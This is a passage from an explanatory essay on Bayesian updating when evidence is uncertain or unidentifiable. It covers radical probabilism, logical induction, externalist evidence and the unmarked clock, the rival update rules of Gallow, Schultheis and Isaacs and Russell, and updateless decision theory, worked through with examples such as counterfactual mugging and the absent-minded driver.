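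Demski accepts that no single update can be irrational on this view, though a long pattern of updates can be. If an agent's probability swings widely around some level forever, a bookmaker can sell it bets when the probability is high and buy them back when it is low. If the things the agent considers 80% likely happen 90% of the time, the bookmaker can profit in the long run, though not with certainty. These tests might eventually reveal that someone habitually trusts tea leaves, but they are little help in judging the first time someone does it.

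### A Bayesian whose evidence is hidden

*Radical Probabilism* uses the example of a roommate to explain why unpredictable updates might still be reasonable. She conditionalizes perfectly on everything she perceives, but the man who lives with her can't follow every sight and sound, so her beliefs seem to shift for reasons he can't fully reconstruct. She might mention that a hairball in the neighbour's flat has put her off getting a cat, but this is only a small part of her evidence. He can still judge whether her opinions are sensible.

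Jeffrey thinks people are in much the same position with respect to themselves, except that he doesn't assume their changes of mind come from perfectly certain observations. His view is also more demanding in one way, because his agent must pass the tests for endless swings and inaccurate confidence, which a hidden conditionalizer with a poor set of hypotheses may fail.

Hidden evidence is common when people consult experts. Suppose a collector thinks humans are three times as likely as aliens to have made an artefact. A metallurgist reports that the test results are four times as probable if humans made it than if aliens did. An anthropologist judges the style to be twice as probable if aliens made it. If the two judgements are independent of each other and of what the collector already knew, the combined ratio is 2:1 for humans. She can then raise her odds from 3:1 to 6:1 without understanding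 the metal tests.

But the strength of this update still comes from the metallurgist's knowledge of how metals behave. Moving the model to another person, or to another part of the brain, doesn't explain what makes its numbers right. Demski acknowledges that Jeffrey describes how beliefs move but leaves what moves them largely mysterious.

Rewriting the change as virtual evidence doesn't justify it either, because the ratios are worked out from the change itself. Schwarz makes a similar point about the philosopher Brian Skyrms's method of conditioning on a proposition such as "I am now 60% confident that the cloth is green". This restores conditionalization, but doesn't explain why 60% was the right response.

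### Logical induction and self-trust

Demski points to logical induction for a detailed account of where updates come from. Logical induction is an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed at MIRI. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. It simulates traders who bet on the statements, and sets its probabilities so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

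Such an agent needs some reason to accept the beliefs it will reach later. Demski states an idealised condition of self-trust:

$$P_n(X \mid P_m(X) = y) = y.$$

If the agent learned that it would later give $X$ a probability of 70%, it would adopt 70% now. Skyrms proved this condition in one formalization of radical probabilism. Logical induction satisfies a slightly weaker version, because the exact condition is undesirable in some special cases.

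Self-trust doesn't extend to every belief the agent might end up with. Demski gives the example of a psychedelic pill that rearranges a person's opinions. She has no reason to trust the opinions she would have after taking it, because they wouldn't come from a way of thinking she endorses. Similarly, he notes that a logical inductor comes to trust its future beliefs as the mathematics defines them, but not whatever its computer outputs tomorrow, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the computation.

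Suppose a robot assigns a 10% probability to a fire, and a 10% probability to an overnight fault that would make its computer output 99% regardless of the facts. If there is no fault, it expects its output to average 10%. Its expected output tomorrow is $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 99\%$, or 18.9%, but this gives it no reason to raise its probability today. Its probability today should match the average output it expects without a fault, which is 10%.

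This distinction protects the robot from a fault it foresees, but doesn't help it determine whether one has already occurred. The robot formed its current beliefs earlier, and it can't assume that they came from the process it trusts.

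## Evidence that the agent has but cannot identify

Jeffrey thought an experience might not give an agent any definite proposition to learn. Evidential externalists think it does, but that the agent may be unable to tell which one. On their view, an agent can have $E$ as its total evidence even though $E$ does not entail that $E$ is its total evidence. Gallow uses "evidence" to mean at least whatever it has become rational for the agent to be certain of. An agent could then be rationally certain of $E$ without knowing how much it is entitled to be certain of.

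Zendejas Medina (2023), in *Just as Planned*, gives the example of someone about to open her eyes. If she sees her hand, she learns that she has a hand. If a demon deceives her with an identical experience, she learns only that she is having the experience. If she is deceived, her evidence leaves open that she really sees a hand and so has more evidence than she does. She therefore cannot tell from her evidence what that evidence is. Williamson accepts this description because he identifies evidence with knowledge, and the deceived woman does not know that she has a hand.

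### The unmarked clock

Williamson's other well-known example involves limited eyesight rather than deception. Someone glimpses a distant clock that has one hand and no marks. Suppose the hand is equally likely to be at any of twelve positions. When it is at $n$, she learns only that it is at $n-1$, $n$ or $n+1$. Call this proposition $E_n$.

If the hand is at 3, her evidence is $E_3$, the proposition that it is at 2, 3 or 4. If it is at 4, her evidence is $E_4$, the proposition that it is at 3, 4 or 5. Both are true when the hand is at 3 or 4, so they overlap, and the twelve possible bodies of evidence do not form a partition.

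She also knows how good her eyesight is, so she knows that only a hand at 3 would give her $E_3$. If her evidence settled that $E_3$ was her evidence, she could work out that the hand was exactly at 3, which is more than she has learned. Williamson concludes that she can have evidence without having the evidence that she has it. Like the argument about the woman who slowly warms up, the example depends on a margin for error.

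### Conditioning on having the evidence

Suppose the hand is at 3. If the clock-reader conditionalizes on $E_3$, she gives a probability of one third to each of 2, 3 and 4.

Matthias Hild discussed a different rule, which Miriam Schoenfield later studied too. Let $T_n$ be the proposition that the agent's total evidence is $E_n$. The agent conditions on $T_n$ instead of $E_n$:

$$P_{\text{new}}(A) = P_{\text{old}}(A \mid T_n).$$

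The two rules agree when evidence is transparent, because $E_n$ and $T_n$ are then true in the same circumstances. They give different results in the clock example. Her evidence is $E_3$ only when the hand is at 3, so conditioning on $T_3$ makes her certain that the hand is at 3.

Schoenfield showed that an agent expects its beliefs to be most accurate if it follows this rule. One way to score inaccuracy is to give the true position the value 1 and every other position 0, then add up the squared differences between these values and the agent's probabilities. Certainty in the true position scores 0 and certainty in a false one scores 2. An agent that assigns one third to each of three positions, including the true one, scores $4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9$, or about 0.67. Schoenfield's theorem covers any strictly proper measure, meaning one by which an agent with coherent probabilities always expects its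 own probabilities to score better than any others.

The theorem holds because the propositions $T_n$ form a partition, even though the propositions $E_n$ do not. The agent needs one response for each cell of that partition, and it expects conditioning on the cell to be the most accurate response. Hild also gave a Dutch book argument for the same rule.

Most externalists want to keep conditionalization, but two of the best-known arguments for it seem to support a rule that always leaves the agent certain of what its evidence is. Das (2018), in *Accuracy and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, also argues that accuracy-based defences of a related rule are in tension with externalism, because they assume that agents have perfect access to their own evidence.

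### Why the clock-reader cannot follow the rule

Accuracy cannot be the only test of a rule. An agent would be most accurate if she became certain of every truth, but rationality does not require omniscience, so defenders of accuracy arguments compare only the rules that are available to the agent. Externalists say that Hild and Schoenfield's rule can also be unavailable. To follow it, the clock-reader would have to respond differently when the hand is at 3 than when it is at 4, and her eyesight is not good enough for that, even though she is already as attentive as she can be.

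However, conditionalizing on $E_n$ also requires a different response at each position. If the hand is at 3 and she takes her evidence to be $E_4$, she will assign probability 1/3 to each of 3, 4 and 5. Schultheis accepts this consequence in *Accurate Updating*. Like Isaacs and Russell, she distinguishes between following a rule and planning to follow it, which she calls adopting the rule. Schoenfield's theorem is about following a rule, so it does not show which rule a fallible agent should adopt.

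### A problem with conditionalizing on overlapping evidence

Gallow uses a game like the Monty Hall problem to argue against one possible externalist reply, that the clock-reader should plan to conditionalize on $E_n$ and accept occasional mistakes. A player guesses that a ball is under the second of three cups. Bonnie, who knows where it is, will show her that either cup 1 or cup 3 is empty. Suppose the player's total evidence will be either "not under cup 1" or "not under cup 3". These propositions overlap, since both are true if the ball is under cup 2. Conditionalizing on either raises her probability for cup 2 from one third to one half.

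She can therefore be sure before the game that she will become more confident that the ball is under cup 2. This violates the requirement that present belief match expected future belief. Bernhard Salow shows how she could exploit such a violation to deceive herself. If she wants to believe that she is popular, she asks a friend who knows the truth to put the ball under cup 2 if she is, and otherwise to toss a coin to choose between cups 1 and 3. The friend then shows her that cup 1 or cup 3 is empty. Her probability of being popular rises from 1/3 to 1/2. Repeating the game raises it to 2/3, 4/5 and 8/9, whether or not she is popular.

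The contestant in the Monty Hall problem could avoid this error by conditioning on what the host did, but the externalist cannot assume that an agent always has evidence of that kind. An externalist could deny that such games are possible, but Gallow thinks this would be implausible. Salow concludes that externalism is false. Gallow is undecided about externalism but thinks an externalist should give up conditionalization.

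Gallow also considers a reply based on work by Adam Elga. After the game, the player doesn't know what her evidence is, so perhaps she should defer only to the opinion she would then have if someone told her. If she learned that her evidence was "not under cup 1", her probability for cup 2 would return to one third. Gallow answers that the player can work out that conditionalization requires one half whichever evidence she has, so being unsure which she has gives her no reason to distrust that figure.

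### Planning for one's own mistakes

Gallow explains his alternative with a parable. A woman in a windowless room sees a number on a screen and tries to press the button with that number. Each button sets her probabilities, which appear on a display outside the room. Her hands shake, so she sometimes presses a neighbouring button without noticing. She can't control which button she ends up pressing, but she can decide in advance what each button will do.

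The screen represents her experience and the buttons represent the updates she has planned. If button 3 made her certain that the screen showed 3, then pressing it by mistake would make her certain of something false. She should instead set each button to allow for every number she might have seen before pressing it. Let $U_n$ be the proposition that she makes the update she planned for $T_n$, whether or not $T_n$ is true. After that update, her probability for $A$ should be

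$$P_n(A) = \sum_m P_{\text{old}}(A \mid T_m)\,P_{\text{old}}(T_m \mid U_n).$$

Suppose the clock-reader responds to her actual evidence 80% of the time, and to the evidence for each neighbouring position 10% of the time. All positions are equally likely, so when she makes the update for 3, there is an 80% chance that the hand is at 3 and a 10% chance each that it is at 2 or 4, and she should adopt those probabilities. Gallow gets the same figures for a clock with four positions.

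She is now certain only that the hand is at 2, 3 or 4, which is what the externalist said she could learn. In Gallow's model, her evidence is limited because she might respond to the wrong thing. She also remains unsure of her own beliefs, and is only 66% confident that she made the update for 3.

Gallow proves that this rule maximises expected accuracy among the strategies available to her, for strictly proper measures that score each proposition separately by its truth and probability. He also shows that she can never expect the rule to make her more confident, so she could not use it to persuade herself that she is popular. If she is certain that she will make no mistakes, the rule becomes Hild and Schoenfield's.

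The rule also offers a possible answer to the input problem for Jeffrey's rule. Suppose a cloth is equally likely to be blue, violet or green. In dim light, an observer takes a blue cloth for blue 70% of the time, a violet one for blue 20% of the time and a green one for blue 10% of the time. If she makes the update for blue, she should give the colours probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. These probabilities come from how often she takes each colour for blue and how likely each colour was to begin with.

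For the robot with the faulty circuit, Gallow's formula gives a 41% probability of a fire when it makes the update for "hot", just as conditioning on $A^*$ did. Unlike conditioning on $A^*$, the formula doesn't require the robot to be certain of having received any particular message.

Schwarz takes such cases as a reason to stop talking about evidence. He discusses an agent who always recognises her friend but sometimes mistakes a stranger for her. Suppose the friend and the stranger are equally likely to walk in, and the agent mistakes the stranger for her friend half the time. Then two thirds of the people she takes for her friend really are her friend, so she should plan to adopt a probability of two thirds. An externalist like Williamson would say that when it really is her friend, she can be certain of it. Schwarz thinks we need to describe only which facts her beliefs can reliably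 respond to.

### Schultheis's continuity argument

Schultheis shows that a fallible agent can have an accuracy-based reason to reject conditionalization even if she cannot reliably follow Hild and Schoenfield's rule. Schultheis modifies that rule so that the agent conditions both on her evidence being what she takes it to be and on her having identified it correctly. In the clock case, this makes the agent certain that the hand is at the centre of the range of positions allowed by the evidence she thinks she has.

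Let $x$ be her confidence that she will identify her evidence correctly. If $x = 1$, adopting a rule amounts to following it, so Schoenfield's theorem implies that she expects the modified rule to be more accurate than conditionalization. The expected inaccuracy of both rules changes continuously with $x$, so she still expects the modified rule to be more accurate when $x$ is slightly below 1.

The table shows squared-error scores for the clock, assuming the clock-reader is right 80% of the time and otherwise off by one position. Lower scores are better.

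| What she does after taking her evidence to be $E_3$ | Probabilities of 2, 3 and 4 | Score if she is right | Score if she is off by one | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalizes on $E_3$ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Uses Schultheis's modified rule | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Uses Gallow's rule | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.46 | 0.34 |

Conditionalizing always gives the true position a probability of one third, because it is among the three remaining positions even when her guess is mistaken. The modified rule has an expected score of $2(1-x)$, so it beats conditionalization whenever she is more than two thirds confident of being right. Schultheis says that in some models of the clock, any confidence above 50% is enough. She doesn't need an unusual ability to plan to become certain, since the plan may fail.

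This result is a serious problem for justifying conditionalization by accuracy alone. It doesn't show that an agent should adopt the modified rule, which does worse than Gallow's in the table and leaves her certain of a false position a fifth of the time. The result also depends on Schultheis's assumption that inaccuracy has a maximum. A logarithmic score has no maximum and gives certainty in a falsehood an infinite penalty, so the modified rule would do worse on that score for any $x$ below 1.

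She also criticises the argument that an agent should condition on its own guess about its evidence. This rule is close to Gallow's, and the two are identical for the positions of the clock. To condition on its guess, the agent must know what it has guessed. Externalists should deny that agents always know this, because guesses are no easier to identify without error than feelings are.

Whether the objection affects Gallow's rule depends on how the agent works. If a machine has a fixed response to each possible result, its designer can include every slip before the final response in the error rates, and the machine never has to identify its guess. A person who has to work out the right probabilities after looking could make a further mistake. Gallow's rule covers only agents who are sure to make one of their planned updates, even if it is the wrong one. He says he has no advice for an agent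 that might end up with probabilities it never planned to have.

### Which plans an agent has to carry out

Zendejas Medina's defense of conditionalizing on $E$ doesn't mention mistakes. He points out that the accuracy and Dutch book arguments both have two steps. The first shows that a certain plan is best before the evidence arrives, and the second is the assumption that a rational agent will carry it out. He thinks Hild's and Schoenfield's versions go wrong at the second step.

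Suppose a poker player decides that raising is the best plan if she has the best hand. She does have the best hand, but she can't see the other players' cards, and their behaviour suggests that she is losing. She is not irrational if she doesn't raise, because she hasn't learned that her plan's condition is true. The clock-reader is in the same position. Her best plan for $T_3$, the condition that $E_3$ is her evidence, is to become certain of 3. When the clock hand is at 3, $T_3$ is true, but she has learned only $E_3$, not $T_3$. She is therefore required to carry out her best plan for $E_3$, not her best plan for $T_3$.

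He derives this requirement from two principles. The first is that learning $E$ gives an agent no reason to revise her plans for $E$, because it rules out none of the possibilities those plans covered. For example, when someone has planned to wear a raincoat if it rains, learning that it is raining gives her no reason to take an umbrella instead. The second is that an agent whose evidence entails $E$ will carry out the plan she prefers for $E$.

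It remains to show which plan for $E$ is best. The clock-reader cannot combine her plans for $E_1$, $E_2$ and so on into one complete plan, because the conditions overlap and the plans would conflict. Zendejas Medina instead compares two plans that do the same thing if $E$ is false and differ only if it is true. Let $V(\phi, w)$ be the value of act $\phi$ in world $w$. The parts for when $E$ is false cancel out, so the agent should prefer $\phi$ to $\psi$ only if

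$$\sum_{w \in E} P_{\text{old}}(w \mid E)\,V(\phi, w) \;\geq\; \sum_{w \in E} P_{\text{old}}(w \mid E)\,V(\psi, w).$$

If the act is adopting probabilities, and the value of the act is the accuracy of those probabilities, then the best choice under any strictly proper measure of accuracy is $P_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid E)$. This is conditionalization, and the argument does not depend on evidence being transparent.

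A second version uses bets rather than accuracy. Suppose a ticket pays a dollar if the hand is at 3. Before looking, the clock-reader values the ticket at about 33 cents on the condition that the hand is at 2, 3 or 4. If she learned only that this condition holds and then paid 90 cents for the ticket, she would abandon her plan without having learned anything that could justify doing so.

Zendejas Medina regards Gallow's rule as meant for agents who may fail to carry out their plans, and his own as meant for ideal agents who lack only information. The two rules still differ for ideal agents, because Gallow's makes an agent certain of its evidence whenever the agent is certain that it will carry out its plans correctly.

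This account explains why the clock-reader need not become certain of 3, but it has trouble with the three cups. Suppose the player sells a bookmaker a ticket that pays $6 if the ball is under cup 2. She charges $2, which is fair at a probability of one third. After Bonnie shows her an empty cup, she conditionalizes and buys the ticket back for $3. She loses $1 wherever the ball is, and she can foresee this without knowing which evidence she will have. So she has a reason to avoid these updates even if no principle about plans forbids them. Zendejas Medina's rule also gives no guidance to an agent that is likely to mistake $E_3$ for $E_4$, as embedded agents usually are.

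### The reply that the evidence is an appearance

Internalists hold that the clock-reader's evidence is only how the hand looks to her, not a fact about the clock. The possible appearances form a partition, so she can conditionalize on the one she has. Suppose that, wherever the hand is, it looks to be there 80% of the time and at each neighbouring position 10% of the time. If it now looks to be at 3, she should give 80% probability to 3 and 10% each to 2 and 4.

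This is the same result that Gallow's rule gives. The internalist treats the error as sensory noise between the clock and the appearance, whereas in Gallow's model it is a misreading that occurs after the evidence has arrived. Choosing between them is again a choice of where to draw the boundary. The internalist's reply requires some noise or coarseness in the appearances, because if each position always produced its own slightly different appearance, certainty about the appearance would make her certain of the position.

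Gallow describes another kind of internalist who appeals to introspection. Suppose someone sneaks a look under one of three cups without knowing in advance which it will be. She might learn only "not under cup 1", or only "not under cup 2", and these propositions can both be true. But she also learns which of the two she has become certain of, and the propositions about how her beliefs have changed form a partition. Salow and Robert Stalnaker instead reject the assumption, in the clock example, that the clock-reader has learned the exact limits of her eyesight. Without that assumption, she cannot infer the hand's position from knowing what her evidence is.

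Externalists mainly answer that people can misidentify appearances too. Schultheis describes someone who feels cold but believes she does not, because the mechanism that detects this feeling misfires. Her evidence may not reveal the fault. Like the example of the woman who warms up slowly, this one relies on a claim about how reliably people detect their own feelings, which internalists can dispute.

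Another worry is that evidence about appearances is too weak to support beliefs about the world. Some internalists respond by counting propositions such as "there is a red tomato here" as evidence even when false. Dutant and Littlejohn object in *Even if it might not be true, evidence cannot be false* that a Penrose triangle, a drawing in which each side seems closer than the next, would then give the viewer contradictory evidence. A contradiction entails everything, so her evidence would support every hypothesis equally.

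Dutant and Littlejohn suggest that internalists might do better to identify evidence with experiences themselves, which are neither true nor false. But an agent can conditionalize only on something it assigns a probability to, so this version of internalism would need something like the labels in Schwarz's robot.

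## Choosing a plan before the data arrive

Gallow's rule lets an agent plan for its own slips, but it starts from a list of the propositions that the agent might have as evidence. Isaacs and Russell do without the list. They recommend adopting the plan that is expected to make the agent's beliefs most accurate, given how reliably the agent carries out plans. An agent can choose its actions in the same way, by picking a response to every possible input before any arrives, and it may then never have to determine what it has observed.

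### Following a rule and planning to follow it

For Isaacs and Russell, a rule assigns a set of probabilities to each state of the world. The most accurate is the truth rule, which assigns probability 1 to whichever state is actual. An agent that followed this rule would know everything, but one that only plans to follow it has to guess which state is actual and become certain of its guess.

In their first example, a parent wants to predict whether her daughter will be cranky in the evening. The girl naps on about half of afternoons. She is usually cheerful after a nap and often cranky without one, and we can suppose that each pattern holds 80% of the time. If the parent plans to follow the truth rule, she will become certain of a cheerful evening after a nap and a cranky one otherwise, and she will be wrong one time in five. Her expected squared-error score, where lower is better, is 0.40,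 compared with 0.32 if she plans to conditionalize on whether the girl napped.

The parent can always tell whether her daughter napped, so if she plans to conditionalize, she will succeed. The reader of the unmarked clock may fail to follow her plan, because she can misread the hand's position. Isaacs and Russell assume that she is equally likely to take the hand to be at its true position or at either neighbouring one. She might therefore do what a rule prescribes for position 3 when the hand is at 2 or 4. So a rule she is sure to follow must prescribe the same probabilities for 2, 3 and 4 and, by the same reasoning, for every position on the dial, which means that it ignores the clock. Restricting her to such rules would be a mistake, because she can read the clock to within one position.

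### A model of slips

Isaacs and Russell represent slips with what they call a guess model. Let $P(s,t)$ be the probability that the true state is $s$ and the agent responds as if it were $t$. The agent then adopts the probabilities $f_t$ that it planned for $t$. They prove that under any strictly proper measure of accuracy, exactly one plan is best:

$$f_t(s) = \frac{P(s,t)}{\sum_{s'} P(s',t)}.$$

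In other words, the probabilities planned for $t$ should match how often each state leads the agent to respond as if it were in $t$. The proof assumes that the agent always carries out its plan for some state, even if that is the wrong state, and that the plan it adopts doesn't affect how likely each slip is.

A partition of states plays the traditional role of evidence when the best plan is to conditionalize on its true cell. A second theorem gives the two conditions for this. The agent must never respond to a state in one cell as if it were in another, and within a cell its response must carry no information about which state is actual. The robot with the faulty circuit violates the first condition for the contents of its register, because it sometimes responds to "cold" as if it were "hot". Its best plan for "hot" is to assign fire a probability of 41%, as under Gallow's rule. The analysis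 thus determines what an agent's evidence is, and it implies that some agents have none.

When the clock-reader responds as if the hand were at 3, it is equally likely to be at 2, 3 or 4, so by this formula she should give each position a probability of one third. Conditionalizing on $E_3$, the proposition that the hand is at one of those positions, gives the same result. Isaacs and Russell conclude that planning to conditionalize is the single best plan, even though she will conditionalize on the wrong proposition two times in three. The plan's expected score is 0.67 (lower is better), compared with 0.92 for ignoring the clock and 1.33 for planning to follow the truth rule.

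Yet conditionalization did worse than Gallow's rule for a clock-reader who was right 80% of the time. Schwarz finds the clock result puzzling, because the plan in the proof looks more like Gallow's rule, and he doesn't resolve the puzzle. The error rates explain it. With equal chances of one third, the two rules give the same answer, but for the clock-reader who is right 80% of the time, the formula agrees only with Gallow's rule. So the clock result doesn't justify conditionalizing on overlapping evidence in general.

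### Mistaking a stranger for a friend

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio's case of the woman who takes half of all strangers for her friend shows how far the best plan can depart from conditionalization. When the woman responds as if she sees her friend, she should plan to assign a probability of 2/3 to its being her friend, as before. When she responds as if she sees a stranger, she is always right, so she should plan to be certain that it is a stranger.

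An externalist might say that her evidence identifies her friend when her friend walks in, and leaves both possibilities open when a stranger does. Conditionalizing on this evidence would make her certain in the first case and leave her credence at 1/2 in the second. The table compares the plans by squared error.

| Plan | Probability of "friend" if she responds as if to her friend | Probability of "friend" if she responds as if to a stranger | Expected score |
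|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize on the externalist's evidence | 1 | 1/2 | 0.63 |
| Follow the truth rule | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Keep the old probabilities | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| The best plan | 2/3 | 0 | 0.33 |

Planning to conditionalize is worse than ignoring who came in. It leaves her certain of a falsehood a quarter of the time, and it doesn't use the one response that never misleads her. The best plan reverses the externalist's advice, because it prescribes certainty for the stranger and doubt for the friend. It also doesn't always amount to conditionalizing on a proposition about who came in, since she hasn't ruled out either possibility when her probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

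Bernhard Salow suggests that someone in her position could introspect. If she notices that she doesn't feel sure, she can infer that the person is a stranger. Isaacs and Russell stipulate that her introspection fails in the same way as her eyesight, so she also has trouble identifying an ambiguous feeling. A machine could have this problem if the circuit that monitors its camera failed whenever the camera did.

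### Whether the guess is evidence after all

The best plan gives the same results as conditioning on "my guess is $t$". A defender of the fixed boundary could object that the guess is therefore the agent's evidence, and that Isaacs and Russell have only renamed $A^*$, the proposition that a certain message arrived. They reply that the states in their model don't include guesses, so the model doesn't imply anything about how sure the agent should be of its own guess. The guess can even be a "mere calculation aid", much like the labels in Schwarz's robot, rather than a real event in the agent's mind.

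This reply also answers Schultheis's objection that an agent can condition on its guess only if it knows what it guessed. An agent can carry out a plan without any belief about which part of the plan it is carrying out. Any machine that implements the plan still has some component that selects the response, and an engineer could describe what reaches that component as a message. The engineer can therefore still draw a boundary there, but the agent no longer has to be certain of anything at that boundary.

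Guess models don't cover an agent that might end up with probabilities it never planned to have, and Gallow had no advice for that case. Isaacs and Russell's example is a woman whose brother, an oboist, hopes to get into a music school. His chance is 90% if he wins a competition and 10% if he loses, but she is too emotionally involved to hold either of those probabilities. If she aims for 80% or more, she becomes certain that he will get in, and if she aims for 20% or less, she becomes certain that he won't. If she aims for anything in between, she ends up at 50%.

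Suppose he wins. If she aims high, she has a 10% chance of being certain of a falsehood, so her expected squared-error score is 0.2. Staying at 50% scores 0.5, so by this measure she should aim high. By the logarithmic measure she should stay at 50%, because the penalty for being certain of a falsehood is infinite. For the clock and the friend, the best plan was the same under every strictly proper measure, but here she must decide how bad it is to be confidently wrong before she can choose a plan.

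### Schwarz's objections to the model

Schwarz agrees that an unreliable agent shouldn't always plan to conditionalize, but he finds guess models unhelpful. Conditionalizing on a sensor reading doesn't seem to involve a guess about which world is actual, and even if some plans did require a guess, he sees no reason for every plan to use the same one. The reply that guesses only record error rates answers part of this objection, but it doesn't justify assuming that those rates are the same for every plan. For example, a woman who planned to become certain might look more carefully at the person in the doorway.

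Schwarz also doubts that every update available to an unreliable agent amounts to an attempt to follow some rule. If some updates don't, the theorems identify the best plan only within a restricted set. He thinks the restrictions are implausible, but admits that he has no better account of which updates an agent with limited sensitivity can carry out.

His other complaint is that the theory treats irrationality and bad sensors alike. We can ask which of three probabilities is best for the oboist's sister, but we should add that all three are wrong, since she ought to be 90% confident. But having an imperfect temperature sensor is not irrational. This distinction is plausible for people but harder to draw inside a machine, where the circuit that reads a register and the circuit that stores the resulting probability can fail for the same physical reason.

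Schwarz points out that a thorough externalist could reject Isaacs and Russell's averaging over good and bad cases. They might hold that when the friend really walks in, the woman should be certain it is her friend, even though the same disposition would mislead her when a stranger walks in. But this advice doesn't help someone designing an agent, who has to choose a single disposition for both cases.

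### Policies for action

A plan for belief is useful to an agent mainly because it acts on its beliefs, so it could plan its actions directly. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed a procedure for doing this, which others later called updateless decision theory. The agent has a program $S$ and an input $X$, a string of bits that contains all its memories and sensory data, and it must produce an output $Y$. Dai represents each way the universe might be as a larger program that runs $S$ at one or more points. The agent finds every point at which such a program would run $S$ on $X$, works out what would follow from each possible output $Y$ at those points, and picks the one whose consequences it prefers.

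McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of this version and of a later one in which the agent chooses a whole policy $f$ from inputs to outputs. The value of a policy is

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E).$$

Here $E$ is a complete account of how all the candidate universes run, $U(E)$ is its utility, and $M(f,E)$ is the probability that they would run that way if the agent's policy were $f$. The agent finds the best policy $f^*$ without looking at its input $X$, then responds with $f^*(X)$.

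The later version, which chooses a whole policy at once, matters when different inputs call for coordinated responses. Suppose two copies of a robot receive the inputs "1" and "2", and they succeed only if they press different buttons. A copy that chooses only a response to "1" has to guess how the other will respond to "2". If both copies choose the whole policy in the same way, they arrive at the same assignment of buttons to inputs.

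In both versions, an updateless agent keeps its prior probabilities and uses the input only to select a response, whereas AIXI uses the input to eliminate hypotheses. If a faulty circuit sometimes delivers "hot" when the register holds "cold", the candidate universes can include this fault. The agent then weighs the false alarms when it chooses how to respond to "hot", without having to conclude which word the register holds.

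### When a policy agrees with updating

In ordinary cases the best policy is the one the agent would reach by conditionalizing and then acting. Suppose that each world $w$ delivers one input $x_w$, and that the outcome depends only on the world and the agent's response to that input. Grouping worlds by input gives

$$\sum_w P(w)\,U(w, f(x_w)) = \sum_x P(x) \sum_w P(w \mid x)\,U(w, f(x)).$$

Each input contributes a separate term to the total, and $f(x)$ appears only in the term for $x$. The agent can therefore maximise each term separately by conditionalizing on the arrival of $x$ and choosing the best action. Dai illustrates this agreement between planning and updating with an urn of five red and five white balls. An agent that wants the best average score for its predictions should begin with a probability of 1/2 for red. If the first ball is red, it should lower this to 4/9 for the next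 ball, as Bayes' theorem requires.

The separation fails when the outcome in one world depends on how the agent would respond to an input it doesn't receive there. In counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov introduced in 2009, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for \$100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent \$10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's version the agent starts with \$100. A policy of paying leaves it with nothing on heads and \$10,100 on tails, for an average of \$5,050, while a policy of refusing leaves it with \$100 either way. An agent that first updates on heads considers only the \$100 it would lose, so it refuses. According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories, causal and evidential, refuse at that point,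 although before the toss they would have seen the value of agreeing to pay.

### The absent-minded driver

Choosing a policy in advance can also give a different answer from updating without a predictor, if the same input arrives at several times or places. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver who must take the second exit off a highway to get home. Getting home has a payoff of 4, taking the first exit leads to a dangerous area and has a payoff of 0, and passing both exits means a night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The exits look the same to him, and at each one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

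If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. Suppose instead that he continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, deciding at random each time. He reaches home with probability $p(1-p)$ and the motel with probability $p^2$, so the plan is worth

$$V(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The slope, $4 - 6p$, is zero at $p = 2/3$, so the best plan is to continue with probability 2/3, which has an expected value of 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein note that randomising can beat every fixed plan only if the agent might face the same input twice along one path. Orseau and Ring's agent gained from acting at random for the same reason.

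The difficulty begins when he reaches an intersection and asks where he is. He always reaches the first, and he reaches the second two thirds as often, so he gives the first a probability of $1/(1 + 2/3)$, or 60%. Call this $\alpha$. If he now reconsiders his plan, its value seems to be

$$\alpha\,(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p),$$

because from the second intersection he gets 4 for exiting and 1 for continuing. With $\alpha = 0.6$, this is greatest at $p = 1/3$. He now wants to exit twice as often as he had planned, although he has learned nothing. He knew before setting out that he would reach an intersection.

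If he did change his plan, his probability of being at the first intersection would change too, and he would have to reconsider again. This process settles only at $p = 4/9$, where the plan is optimal given the belief it produces. Piccione and Rubinstein call this plan the only time-consistent strategy. But its expected payoff is only 32/27, or about 1.19, so a driver who follows it does worse on average than one who sticks to the original plan.

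The calculation at the intersection holds $\alpha$ fixed while varying the policy that determines it. A commenter on Dai's *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009) substituted $\alpha = 1/(1+p)$ and found that the expression then peaks at about $p = 0.53$. This is still wrong because the average counts a trip that reaches both intersections twice, although its payoff is received only once. Counting each trip once restores $4p - 3p^2$.

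Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a way of reasoning at the intersection that does support the plan. The driver assumes that he will continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, whatever he does at this one. Exiting then gives him $0.4 \times 4$, or 1.6. Continuing gives him $0.6 \times (\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1) + 0.4 \times 1$, which is also 1.6, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes this kind of test, but they don't regard the assumption as valid everywhere. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that there was never an inconsistency or a paradox, even though the considerations at the two stages differ. Dai objects to their approach on practical grounds, since the driver could simply remember the best plan or work it out again at each intersection.

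An updateless agent does this without assigning any probability to being at the first intersection. That is an advantage, because it isn't obvious what the probability should be. Suppose a driver continues with probability 1/2 at each intersection. If he counts visits to intersections over many trips, 2/3 of them are to the first. If he instead divides the probability of each trip equally among the intersections he reaches on it, the first gets 3/4. Piccione and Rubinstein use the first method, but have no firm view about which is right.

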